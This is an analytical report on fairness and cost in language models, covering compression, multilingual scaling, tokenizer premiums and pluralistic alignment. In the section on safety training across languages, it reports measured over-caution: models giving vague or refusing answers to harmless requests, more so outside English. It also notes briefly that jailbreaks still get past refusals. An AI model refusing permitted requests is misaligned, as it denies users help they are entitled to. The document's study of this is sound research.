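Pruning may harm fairness more than quantization does in language models too. *Less Is More?* (2025) tested three pruning methods on models that summarise people's opinions, and found that removing more weights could make the summaries less fair while their measured quality held up. The pruning method affected fairness more than the sample text used to guide it.

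### Fairness under five kinds of quantization

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* measures stereotypes and unequal performance across five quantization methods and three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. All the methods lowered the overall fairness scores of Gemma and Llama, but many raised Qwen's. Safety fell more consistently. The 8-bit methods were generally steadier than the two 4-bit ones, AWQ and GPTQ.

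The evidence on unequal performance is weak. In one test, Jigsaw, models judge whether comments that mention groups such as women or Muslims are toxic, and the score gives extra weight to the groups on which the model does worst. Gemma's score fell the most, from 0.49 to 0.41 under AWQ, but guessing scores 0.5, so Gemma couldn't do the task even before compression. Llama and Qwen lost less than 0.01. An appendix gives different scores for the same test. Llama's drop under GPTQ is 0.12 there but 0.002 in the main results.

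Results outside English were less stable in tasks that required following instructions. After GPTQ compression, Llama's safe replies to harmful requests fell from 83% to 79% in English, from 32% to 15% in Arabic and from 15% to 7% in Korean. Llama's unsafe replies in Korean also fell, from 26% to 21%, because it produced more nonsense and irrelevant text, which counts as neither safe nor unsafe. Qwen, by contrast, became more harmful in Korean, with unsafe replies rising from 10% to 14%. On a test of stereotyped sentences, however, English scores moved more than French ones.

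### Protecting the weights that matter

The remedy in the same paper is to leave some weights uncompressed. It gives each weight a score,

score = effect on fairness − β × effect on general ability

where each effect is the average squared slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and β sets how much general ability counts. The researchers add a similar score for safety, keep the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and store the rest at 4. Their main tests keep 60% of the weights, which takes

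0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight

on average, nearly three times as much as plain 4-bit storage. They also tried smaller shares on Llama, which has 8 billion weights. The memory figures below follow from the same sum and ignore the overhead of recording which weights are protected, which could add up to a gigabyte.

| Weights kept at 16 bits | Memory | StereoSet (fairness) | SafetyBench accuracy | Harmful replies |
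|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AWQ) | 4 GB | 65.8 | 75.9% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 6.4 GB | 67.0 | 73.8% | 4.8% |
| 40% | 8.8 GB | 67.1 | 76.1% | 5.1% |
| 60% | 11.2 GB | 67.0 | 75.7% | 4.3% |
| All (original) | 16 GB | 66.3 | 76.5% | 6.1% |

A model earns a high StereoSet score by choosing sensible sentences without favouring stereotypes. Protecting 20% of the weights improved this score as much as protecting 60%, though accuracy on safety questions was two points lower than with AWQ. The choice of weights also matters. When the researchers protected the 60% that mattered most for general ability and least for fairness, the model was less fair than with plain AWQ.

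Some of the gains are too large for the explanation offered. With 60% protected, the share of Llama's Korean replies that were safe rose to 66%, compared with 15% for the original. Keeping some of the original weights might preserve the original's behaviour, but it can't by itself explain a 51-point improvement. A developer with room for 11 gigabytes could also use an 8-bit version, which takes about 8 gigabytes and stayed close to the original on most of these tests.

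### Helping a small group without a larger model

Cleaner data may reduce the need for capacity. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine 1,230 ImageNet pictures. About half were pictures that pruned and unpruned models usually labelled differently. Of this half, 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, and 59% showed several objects, compared with 40%. Even the unpruned model labelled only 40% of such pictures correctly. If a model uses capacity to memorise wrong labels, correcting them could free some of that capacity for rare cases that matter.

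Disagreements between compressed and original models also help developers find problems with little effort. In a 2020 study, Hooker and colleagues found that under-represented features appeared disproportionately often in the photographs on which the two models disagreed. An auditor can start with those photographs without first labelling everyone's age or sex.

Another option is to change the training objective, for example by giving the two groups equal weight. In the example with 1,000 cases, that means counting each minority case 19 times. The compressed model might then lose ten majority answers instead of ten minority ones. Overall accuracy would still be 94%, but majority accuracy would fall from 95.8% to 94.7%, while minority accuracy would stay at 80%. In practice, keeping those ten minority answers may mean losing more than ten majority ones, because a rare case can take more capacity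 to store than a common one.

Tran and colleagues tried something similar, training the network so that every group's loss matched the average. With larger networks, this generally narrowed the gaps between groups with little or no drop in accuracy. Results were mixed for a small network that classified faces by ethnicity, where the groups compared were age groups. With half the weights pruned, balancing the groups both before and after pruning cut the gap between the best- and worst-served ages from 18.6 points to 14.4, and accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. With 70% pruned, the same method slightly widened the gap. With 90% pruned, balancing after pruning cut the gap from 13.4 points to 5.0 but lowered accuracy from 55.9% to 47.2%. When a model has so little capacity left, its developer may need a larger one to treat the groups equally without serving most people worse.

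## What does it cost to serve all languages equally well?

Thai and Swahili make up a small share of most models' training data. Training a model to serve twice as many languages equally well takes about twice the computation, although the model needs to grow by only about a fifth. Saying the same thing takes more tokens in most other languages than in English, from about a third more in French to as much as 14 times as many in Khmer. Safety training can also leave people who write in these languages with less useful answers, though it clearly did so in only two of the four models that researchers tested.

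### Training one model on more languages

A model has a fixed number of weights, so adding a language can make it worse at the ones it already knows. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured it as part of a study with 774 training runs, on models with 10 million to 8 billion weights. Their training data covers more than 400 languages, and they tested the models on 48. They write a model's loss in one language (its error in predicting text) as

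loss = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^−0.04 / D^β

K is the number of languages, N is the number of weights, and D is the amount of training text in the language being tested. L∞ is the error that no amount of training would remove, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results.

The term with N is the error from having too few weights. Its exponent of 0.11 means that doubling the number of languages multiplies this error by 2^0.11, or about 1.08. The term with D is the error from having too little text, and doubling the number of languages multiplies it by 2^−0.04, or about 0.97. This error falls because learning one language helps a model learn others, so a model trained on a lot of Spanish needs less Portuguese text to learn Portuguese.

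To keep every language at its old level, the developer has to enlarge the model enough to cancel the 8% rise, but can use slightly less text per language. Longpre and colleagues calculate that four times as many languages need 1.4 times the weights and 2.74 times the total text. Doubling the number of languages needs the square roots of those figures, or about 1.18 times the weights and 1.66 times the total text.

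| Languages served | Weights | Text per language | Total text | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | × 1.18 | × 0.83 | × 1.66 | × 1.96 |
| 4 times as many | × 1.40 | × 0.69 | × 2.74 | × 3.84 |
| 8 times as many | × 1.66 | × 0.57 | × 4.54 | × 7.51 |

Adding the new languages to one model nearly doubles the training computation, which is slightly less than the full doubling needed to train a separate model for each one. The mild penalty is that the shared model is 18% larger, so everyone who uses it, including English speakers, needs about 18% more computation for each token.

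If the developer adds languages without enlarging the model, performance tends to fall in all of them. Longpre and colleagues found that English lost the most from multilingual training, probably because training on English helps other languages more than training on them helps English. English was among the five most helpful training partners for 19 of 30 languages. Languages also helped each other more when they shared a script. In models with 2 billion weights, most pairs of languages still interfered slightly with each other, but less so in larger models.

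The formula is less reliable for the languages that most need help. Longpre and colleagues fitted it to mixtures of at most 50 languages, so it provides little evidence about serving 400. They also gave each language an equal share of the training text and didn't account for repeated text. In their data, English has 2.8 trillion tokens, Hindi 7.9 billion and Swahili 770 million. A developer who wants to give Swahili an equal share has to repeat the same text many times, and their curves for Hindi and Swahili show diminishing returns from doing so. For such a language, the shortage of text probably matters more than the 18%.

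Someone who needs only one extra language can start from a finished multilingual model and train it further. In these experiments, doing so worked better than training a new model from scratch until the training run reached 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. One pass through all the Swahili text would be less than 1% of that many tokens.

### The tokenization premium

Once the model is trained, its users pay by the token. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is usually built with byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes, finds the pair that most often occurs together in a sample of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens while words in other languages stay split into several tokens. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*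 (Ovcharov, 2026) shows that the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" takes four tokens in Llama 3.3 and nine in Qwen3, although Qwen3 has the larger vocabulary.

The tokenization premium is

premium = tokens for a text in the language / tokens for the same text in English

so a premium of 1.5 means 50% more tokens. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, counted tokens for 1,997 sentences of English news and their professional translations, using the tokenizers of widely used models.

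| Language | OpenAI (o200k) | Google Gemma 3 | Alibaba Qwen3 | DeepSeek | Meta Llama 3 | Mistral Tekken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.58 | 1.31 |
| Chinese | 1.26 | 1.09 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.52 | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.73 | 1.30 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 2.63 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 8.50 | 14.32 |

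A report that takes 10,000 tokens in English would take 13,400 in Hindi with Google's tokenizer, 16,100 with OpenAI's and 45,600 with Qwen3's. A model that can read 128,000 tokens at once could fit 12 such reports in English, but only seven in Hindi with OpenAI's tokenizer and two with Qwen3's.

*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) converts token premiums into money for a hypothetical customer-support bot that handles 100,000 chats a month, each using 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens in English. At GPT-4o's prices in November 2026, converted from rupees, the bot would cost about $600 a month in English, $944 in Hindi, $1,089 in Marathi and $3,004 in Odia. These estimates assume that customers' messages have the same premium as carefully translated sentences. Prices differ even more between models than between languages, and the Odia bot would cost about $54 a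 month on a model from the Indian company Sarvam.

Long tasks can widen the cost gap between languages. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro when a prompt has up to 200,000 tokens, and $4 when it is longer. Serval simulated an AI agent whose prompt grows by the equivalent of 5,000 English tokens every turn. If French takes 1.41 times as many tokens as English, the French prompt passes the threshold at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. From turn 29 through turn 40, each French turn costs 2.8 times as much as the English one.

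The alphabet explains only part of this. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) counted tokens in 120 pieces of Python tutoring. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Bengali had a premium of 1.56, while Yoruba, which uses the Latin alphabet with extra marks, had one of 2.37. The Yoruba text was machine-translated and checked only for obvious mistakes, so the exact figure may be off. Part of the premium also comes from the languages themselves rather than the tokenizer, because some use more letters to say the same thing. Serval's French texts had 18% more characters than the English ones.

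The bill can still be high when the premium is low, because the bill also depends on how many tokens the English text takes. Serval measured a French premium of 1.45 for the tokenizer that recent Claude models share, which is lower than Llama 3's. But that tokenizer split the English news into 84,000 tokens, compared with 52,000 to 54,000 for the other tokenizers. Customers comparing two companies' prices should count the tokens in an actual document.

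### Do twice as many tokens cost four times as much?

*The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a language needing twice as many tokens as English costs four times as much to train on, because computation in attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones, grows with the square of the text's length. The paper estimates that training the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 would cost $105 million in English and $420 million in such a language.

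That is true of attention, but a model also has to pass every token through its weights, and this part grows only in proportion to length. For a text of n tokens, the computation is roughly

2 × weights × n + 2 × layers × width × n²

where width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. Doubling n doubles the part with n and quadruples the part with n². If attention makes up a share a of the original computation, the total therefore rises by a factor of

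2 × (1 − a) + 4 × a = 2 + 2a

The answer is between two and four, depending on the length of the text. The following results are based on the largest model in Longpre and colleagues' experiments, which has 8.45 billion weights, 40 layers and a width of 3,584.

| Length in English (tokens) | Attention's share of computation | Increase when tokens double |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 3% | × 2.07 |
| 32,768 | 36% | × 2.71 |
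| 131,072 | 69% | × 3.38 |

The factor of four is therefore a limit that only very long texts approach. Many recent models also use forms of attention that require less computation, which keeps the factor closer to two as texts get longer.

Doubling the number of tokens usually only doubles the cost of training. Developers cut training text into pieces of a fixed length, which was 2,048 tokens in Longpre and colleagues' runs, so text with twice as many tokens makes twice as many pieces of the same length. The Llama example should therefore cost about $210 million. Customers' bills usually double too, since companies charge by the token, and Lundin and colleagues' own table of prices for using a model shows costs doubling.

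One study tested models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages and compared accuracy with the number of tokens per word. In all 50 combinations of model and subject, languages with more tokens per word had lower accuracy, though only 12 of these results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The tokenizer may not be what lowers the accuracy, because, as the researchers point out, languages with little training text also tend to get split into more tokens.

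Extra reasoning seemed to narrow the gap between languages. DeepSeek's R1, which reasons before it answers, scored 23 points lower in the African languages than in English, while DeepSeek's V3, which doesn't, scored 34 points lower. If the reasoning is responsible, a developer can reduce the gap by using more inference compute, on top of the extra tokens these users already pay for.

### Fairer tokenizers

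A better tokenizer can reduce both cost and inequality. Arimbur and colleagues measured premiums for 25 written languages of India. The table also compares each tokenizer's English token count with that of GPT-4o's tokenizer.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | English tokens | Hindi premium | Urdu premium | Odia premium | Santali premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100,277 | 1.01 | 4.78 | 4.36 | 12.48 | 12.76 |
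| GPT-4o | 200,019 | 1.00 | 1.57 | 1.66 | 5.01 | 13.72 |
| Sarvam-30B and 105B | 262,144 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.53 | 1.43 | 1.81 |
| Sarvam-1 | 68,096 | 1.17 | 1.14 | 7.41 | 1.43 | 11.78 |

Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the number of tokens needed for the same Hindi text fell by about two-thirds, while the number for English stayed almost the same. The tokenizer shared by Sarvam's two larger models has a premium of at most 2.5 across the 25 languages, and it uses only 1% more tokens for English than GPT-4o's. English speakers lost almost nothing in either case, so the older tokenizers were well short of the Pareto frontier.

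The larger vocabularies take up more memory because each token needs its own row of numbers in the model. If a row has 4,096 numbers, going from GPT-4's vocabulary to Sarvam's adds about 660 million weights. That is under 1% of a model with 100 billion weights, but it would be a large addition to a model with 1 billion.

When the vocabulary is small, adding tokens for one language leaves fewer for the others. Sarvam-1 handles Hindi very well with a vocabulary of only 68,096 tokens, but it needs 17% more tokens for English text and does badly in Urdu and Santali. Serval built a tokenizer for French and English that used 11.5% fewer tokens than Mistral's for French and 3.7% fewer for English, but 30% more for Spanish and 38% more for German.

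A language doesn't need an equal share of the sample text to get most of the benefit. In another of Serval's experiments, the sample contained only French and English and the vocabulary had 50,000 tokens. Raising the French share from zero to a quarter cut the French premium from about 1.8 to 1.17. Raising it further to three-quarters saved only another 2.3% of French tokens and increased the number of English tokens by 3.8%. At the highest French share, the premium fell to about 0.75, largely because English text needed so many more tokens.

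The same effect casts doubt on one hopeful result. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) reports that the tokenizer of Tucano, a Brazilian model, has a lower premium than six global tokenizers for 11 of 13 languages of the Global South that use the Latin alphabet. For Guarani, its premium was 1.61, compared with 2.11 for OpenAI's tokenizer. But Tucano's vocabulary comes from Portuguese, and it splits English into so many tokens that Portuguese has a premium of 0.64, compared with 1.15 for OpenAI's. If both needed the same number of tokens for Portuguese, Tucano would need 1.15 / 0.64 = 1.8 times as many for English. Guarani would then take 1.61 × 1.8 = 2.9 times OpenAI's English count, which is worse than 2.11. Tucano uses fewer tokens for Guarani only if it needs at least 27% fewer than OpenAI's tokenizer for Portuguese, and even Serval's French specialist fell well short of that reduction.

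Câmara's figures for OpenAI's tokenizer don't have this problem, and they show uneven progress. Between the 2023 and 2024 versions, the premium fell from 5.4 to 1.5 for Hindi but only from 10.0 to 6.8 for Amharic.

*Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) chooses new tokens to favour the languages with the worst compression. Such methods help most when developers use them before training, because a model's weights depend on its vocabulary. When Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's finished tokenizer, the French premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43, and a model would still need further training to use the new tokens. Using fewer tokens also doesn't by itself improve a model's answers.

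### What safety training costs in other languages

Suppose an English speaker and a Korean speaker ask the same harmless question, and only the Korean speaker gets a vague answer. The model may simply be worse at Korean, or its safety training may have made it more cautious there. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) tries to separate these explanations by comparing each of four open models with a version of it whose refusals had been removed. Since both versions are about equally good at Korean, a difference between their answers should come mostly from safety training.

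The researchers used 300 harmless requests that look harmful, translated them from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and so had 1,800 test items. GPT-5-mini compared the two versions' answers without being told to consider anything but usefulness. The Safety Cost in a language is

Safety Cost = share of comparisons won by the version without refusals

with ties counting as half. At 50% the two versions are equally useful. The table also gives the share of openly harmful requests that got an unsafe reply from the ordinary, safety-trained model. "Others" is the average of the five languages besides English.

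| Model | Safety Cost, English | Safety Cost, others | Unsafe replies, English | Unsafe replies, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | 5.4% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4% | 39.3% | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | 7.9% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | 6.7% | 7.0% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that users of languages other than English consistently pay more for safety. Their figures support this for Gemma and Qwen2.5, but show almost no difference for Llama and the opposite for Qwen3.

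"Cost" is also a misleading word for some of these results. A Safety Cost of 36.8% means that the judge still preferred the safety-trained Gemma most of the time. Removing a model's refusals probably damages it a little, which would help the safety-trained version win. The table shows that the safety-trained versions of Gemma and Qwen2.5 have a smaller advantage in other languages than in English.

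Some of Gemma's gap may be unrelated to safety. In a repeat of the comparison with 300 ordinary requests, which shouldn't set off any safeguards, Gemma still had a gap of 6.2 points between English and the other languages, about a third of the original 19.3. Qwen2.5's gap disappeared, which is good evidence that safety training caused the original gap.

Refusals explain most of the differences on the requests that look most harmful. On milder requests, both versions usually answered, and the judge mainly preferred answers with more practical detail and wider coverage. A developer who only counts refusals of harmless requests would miss this loss, which adds to the general drop in performance that alignment can cause in any language.

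### The double penalty

Yoon and colleagues found that speakers of some languages get both more harmful replies and more needlessly cautious ones, which they call a double penalty. One would instead expect a trade-off between protection and usefulness. If safety training has less effect in Arabic than in English, for example, Arabic speakers should get more harmful replies but fewer needlessly cautious ones.

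Llama, for example, gave unsafe replies to 15.2% of harmful requests in Arabic and 16.2% in Vietnamese, compared with 7.9% in English. Its Safety Cost was also higher than in English, by 4.6 points in Arabic and 1.8 points in Vietnamese.

The researchers say that most of the languages other than English are in this position. They measure protection by how much safety training lowers the rate of unsafe replies, but by that measure, only nine of their 20 combinations of model and language are. Six of the nine involve Gemma or Qwen2.5, and in those six, protection was weaker by 2.5 points or less, which could easily be chance. The evidence that these two models give less useful answers in other languages is much stronger than the evidence that their protection is weaker.

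### When a low cost is a bad sign

A safeguard that never recognises requests in Thai won't refuse harmless ones, so it doesn't make the model less useful to Thai speakers, but it also won't stop harmful requests. A low Safety Cost is therefore good only if the model also refuses harmful requests in that language. Developers need to report Safety Cost together with the refusal rate for harmful requests.

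Yoon and colleagues think this explains Qwen3's low Safety Cost outside English. The table supports that only weakly, because Qwen3 gave unsafe replies to about 7% of harmful requests in the other languages, nearly the same rate as in English. The Korean results fit the explanation better, with 10.2% unsafe replies and a Safety Cost 13.6 points lower than in English.

A small training experiment makes the idea more plausible. The researchers trained two copies of a raw Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights on the same 60,000 multilingual examples, adding 20,000 more ordinary examples for one copy and 20,000 English safety examples for the other. The Safety Cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages, as expected if English safety training mostly affects how a model behaves in English. This is the cleanest comparison in the paper because it avoids any damage from removing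 refusals. But it covers only Qwen3, the family in which the Safety Cost is higher in English, so it can't confirm the higher Safety Cost in other languages for Gemma and Qwen2.5.

### Can an automated judge compare languages?

All these results depend on an AI judge that may read some languages better than others. Yoon and colleagues asked native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese to compare about 100 pairs of answers each. When both the person and the judge picked a winner, they agreed 88 to 93% of the time. The researchers also translated answers in Chinese, Korean and Thai into English and had the judge compare them again, which changed the average result by less than one point. Nobody compared the judge with native speakers in Arabic, Thai or Vietnamese.

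AI judges can also favour long answers. When the researchers kept only pairs of similar length, the gap between English and the other languages fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points for Gemma and from 10.9 to 8.0 for Qwen2.5. GPT-5.2, a stronger judge, also found slightly smaller gaps. The gap in these two models therefore looks real, but it is probably smaller than in the main figures.

GPT-4o translated the requests, and native speakers rated the Korean and Chinese versions about 4.8 out of 5 for keeping the meaning. But a quarter of the requests in one of the three test sets rely on words with two meanings, such as "kill" for stopping a program. Many languages use a different word there, so the translated request may no longer look harmful. That would make safety training seem less costly outside English, which could explain part of Qwen3's lower costs but not the higher costs in Gemma and Qwen2.5.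 Requests originally written in Korean or Thai would be a better test, since they would contain the words that look alarming in those languages.

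## Does representing many people's values take more computation?

Two people who write in the same language can still want different answers from a model. Representing more groups takes more work, roughly in proportion to their number. Most of that work is asking people what they think, and the computation in published experiments is small. More computation would not preserve all of the disagreement between people, because the usual training methods discard some of it.

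### How preference training averages disagreement away

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to a question about caring for elderly parents, and 40% prefer answer B. A reward model usually treats the chance that someone prefers A as σ(reward of A − reward of B), where σ again gives a value between 0 and 1. To fit these raters, it has to give A a reward 0.41 higher. Reinforcement learning then pushes the main model toward A, while the drift penalty, β, holds it back. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, the finished model's odds of giving A are

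(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

With β = 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the model gives A 60% of the time, as often as people prefer it. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the odds are 58 to 1 and the model gives A 98% of the time, even though the developer collected and used all of the minority's ratings. Direct preference optimization leads to the same formula.

Raising β would restore B without extra computation, whereas adding more chips would not restore it. But raising β would also make the model learn less from the rest of the raters' feedback.

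A single reward also leaves out who prefers what. If nearly everyone in one country prefers A and nearly everyone in another prefers B, the reward model still learns one average. Earlier theoretical work found that this could make users exponentially worse off than under the best possible policy. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the drift penalty's reference model. In a representative case, the loss grows only in proportion to a measure of that mismatch. A developer could reduce the mismatch by having people compare answers from the model it is about to train, which takes new ratings but little computation.

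### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

How much computation a developer needs depends on what "representing" people means. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys three forms of representation that earlier researchers distinguished, and illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

- Overton pluralism means showing the range of views that people actually hold. The model might explain the case for expanding the streets broadly, for expanding them with exemptions, and for keeping things as they are.
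- Steerable pluralism means following a stated perspective faithfully. Told to give priority to people with limited mobility, the model reasons from that priority.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as people do. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model's answers should split the same way.

The computation needed to run a model depends on how it represents people's values. A reply that sets out three views at equal length takes about three times as many output tokens as a reply with one. Steering a model toward particular values adds a sentence or two to the prompt. A model that matches the distribution of views in a population needn't write anything extra, but its developer has to find out what that distribution is.

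### The alignment trilemma

The strongest claim that pluralism needs enormous computation is known as the alignment trilemma and dates from November 2025. It holds that no system trained with RLHF can have all three of these properties:

- Representativeness: the system stays within a small error, ε, of people's values, averaged over the population.
- Tractability: the samples and computation it needs grow no faster than a polynomial, such as the square or cube of the problem's size.
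- Robustness: a small number, δ, limits how badly it can fail when an attacker alters the input or when conditions differ from those in training.

The trilemma's proponents derive a lower bound on computation for a global population, with ε at most 0.01 and δ at most 0.001. The bound grows as 2^d, where d is the number of dimensions along which contexts vary. They also say that developers collect 1,000 to 10,000 samples from fairly similar raters, but that true global representation would take 10 million to 100 million.

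The argument for the bound combines statistical learning theory with robust optimisation. Learning theory addresses how many judgements are needed to bring the error on people's values below ε. Robust optimisation requires the result to hold in the worst context an attacker could pick, as well as on average. Fifty binary features give 2^50 possible contexts, or about 10^15. When the right answer in one context gives no information about the right answer in any other, a developer must examine every context to know how the system should behave, so the work grows with the number of contexts.

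Representativeness is the easy requirement to meet. A random sample can estimate a population's average, and a larger population doesn't need a larger sample. By a standard formula explained below, about 18,400 random answers per question would be enough to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, for Iceland or for the whole world.

Matching the average is also a weak standard of representation. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% of people choose an option and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two percentages gets the overall figure of 50% right but misrepresents both groups.

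The exponential growth comes from the contexts, since the number of people and groups doesn't appear in the exponent. The same reasoning implies that matching one person's values in every possible context would take exponential computation. This reasoning also depends on contexts sharing no useful structure. If each of the 50 features raised or lowered an answer's quality by a fixed amount, a developer would need to learn 51 numbers instead of 10^15.

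Real opinions share structure across topics. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small model to match Americans' answers on one of eight topics, such as religion or the COVID-19 pandemic, and tested it on the others. The model moved closer to people's answers in all but one combination of training and test topics. Training on politics was especially helpful for questions about trust in institutions.

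The trilemma's claim about robustness is better supported. Jailbreaks still get past refusals and filters, and nobody can guarantee that a large language model will behave well in the worst case. But a model trained on one person's preferences would have the same problem, so this is weak evidence that alignment requires more computation because people's values are diverse.

The size of the bound is not very informative either, because the proponents put the requirement anywhere between 10^16 and 10^51 operations. If an operation is one arithmetic step, a computer doing a quadrillion steps per second would reach the lower figure in ten seconds, and GPT-3's pretraining took about 3 × 10^23 operations. The upper figure is far beyond any computer. The proponents acknowledge that worst-case reasoning may overstate the computation needed in particular settings.

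Nayebi, in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, proves a different limit, on how much information a number of agents, including people, must exchange before they roughly agree on a set of objectives. Faster computers can't replace this exchange. The amount of information grows in proportion to the number of objectives. It also grows with the square of the number of agents if they must all agree with each other, or in proportion to the number of people if each person only has to agree with the AI system. The amount can still be large, but it grows far more slowly than 2^d.

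### How many people does a developer have to ask?

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of each group approves of an answer. Hoeffding's bound, a formula that works whatever the true share is, gives the number of random answers needed from each group as

n = ln(2G / p) / (2t²)

where G is the number of groups, t is the margin of error and p is the accepted chance that any of the estimates misses by more than t. The table uses a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, so both t and p are 0.05.

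| Groups | Answers per group | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | 738 |
| 10 | 1,199 | 11,990 |
| 100 | 1,659 | 165,900 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 | 2,120,000 |

Each group needs somewhat more answers as the number of groups rises, because there are more chances for at least one estimate to be wrong. The total so grows slightly faster than the number of groups. Hoeffding's bound is conservative. It gives 738 answers for one group, while the formula pollsters normally use gives about 385.

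The trilemma's sample sizes make more sense as a requirement for measuring many groups. With a margin of error of one percentage point, 10 million answers are enough to cover about 220 groups at once, and 100 million are enough for about 1,800.

Most of this cost is human labour. If each answer takes 30 seconds and people earn $8 an hour, 165,900 answers cost about $11,000. That covers only one question, and a thousand would cost about $11 million. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token. For a model with 8 billion weights and examples of 500 tokens, one pass over 165,900 answers takes about 4 × 10^18 operations, or a little over an hour on a chip that does a quadrillion operations per second. In practice it might take a few hours, which would cost far less than the labour.

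Developers can avoid much of the labour by using existing surveys. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) drew on the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. That is about 1,700 people per country, close to the 1,643 that the formula gives for 92 groups. The survey is about the right size for comparing countries to within 5 points, assuming random samples in which everyone answers.

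The sample is much too small for finer groups. Dividing each country by sex, four age bands and three education levels gives 24 groups of about 71 people, and the margin of error for each group rises to 16 points. Wu and Bodhwani note that statisticians can make such estimates more stable by pooling similar groups, provided they state the assumptions behind the pooling. Pooling takes hardly any computation, but it can hide the differences a developer is looking for.

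### Keeping disagreement in the ratings

A developer can also waste ratings it has paid for. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five replies to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. On average, about three people rated each of the 1,761 replies, and they disagreed in 85% of cases.

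The researchers fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on the toxicity ratings. They varied how they handled disagreement, then used GPT-4o-mini to score the toxicity of the models' replies.

| Ratings used in training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each reply | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One rating chosen at random | 0.146 |
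| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, but averaging the ratings did almost as well. Averaging also discards the disagreement between people, which casts doubt on Ali and colleagues' conclusion that disagreement is a useful signal. Averaging may do better than majority voting because it keeps some of the strength of people's judgements. If two people rate a reply 1 out of 5 and a third rates it 5, the majority's rating is 1 but the average rounds to 2.

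The amount of training data also differs. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 examples, about three times as many as keeping one per reply. Only about 260 replies had unanimous ratings. Averaging, which gives one example per reply, would therefore achieve 95% of the reduction with about a third of the training computation. Five-point ratings may also have done better than yes-or-no ratings (0.242 against 0.198) partly because the yes-or-no version dropped neutral ratings and so had fewer examples.

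How the researchers combined the ratings affected the models' toxicity more than who gave them. Men rated replies as less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. The comparison of aggregation methods measured only toxicity, and a less toxic model isn't necessarily more representative, so the comparison doesn't establish which method best preserves the views of different groups.

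### Training on one country at a time

PLURAL tests representation more directly. Agarwal and colleagues took 100 survey respondents from each of 20 countries and had language models turn their answers into realistic dilemmas, each with a reply the respondent would probably prefer and one they would not. They released roughly 500,000 of these examples. Covering everyone in the survey would take about 78 times as many, which the researchers considered too expensive, so in this case computation did limit how many people were represented.

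They then used direct preference optimization to train a small LoRA adapter on Llama-3.1-8B for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Training each adapter took one pass over about 18,000 examples on a single chip. They tested the adapters on 900 dilemmas from GLOBE, a different cultural framework that places countries on nine dimensions such as assertiveness and respect for hierarchy. The error is the average distance between the model's scores and the country's, on a scale from 1 to 7.

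Training cut the error by 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India, with the other countries in between. Telling the model the user's country cut it by only 1.4% to 6.3%. The only adapter tested for general knowledge, Brazil's, scored 63.7% on a standard exam, up from 63.2%.

The results for India suggest that better data can save computation.

| Training data for India | Examples | Error |
|---|---|---|
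| None | 0 | 1.304 |
| Invented Indian personas | about 5,000 | 1.213 |
| Survey-based examples | about 5,000 | 1.069 |
| All survey-based examples | about 18,000 | 0.943 |

Examples based on real survey answers reduced the error more than twice as much as the same number of examples based on invented people.

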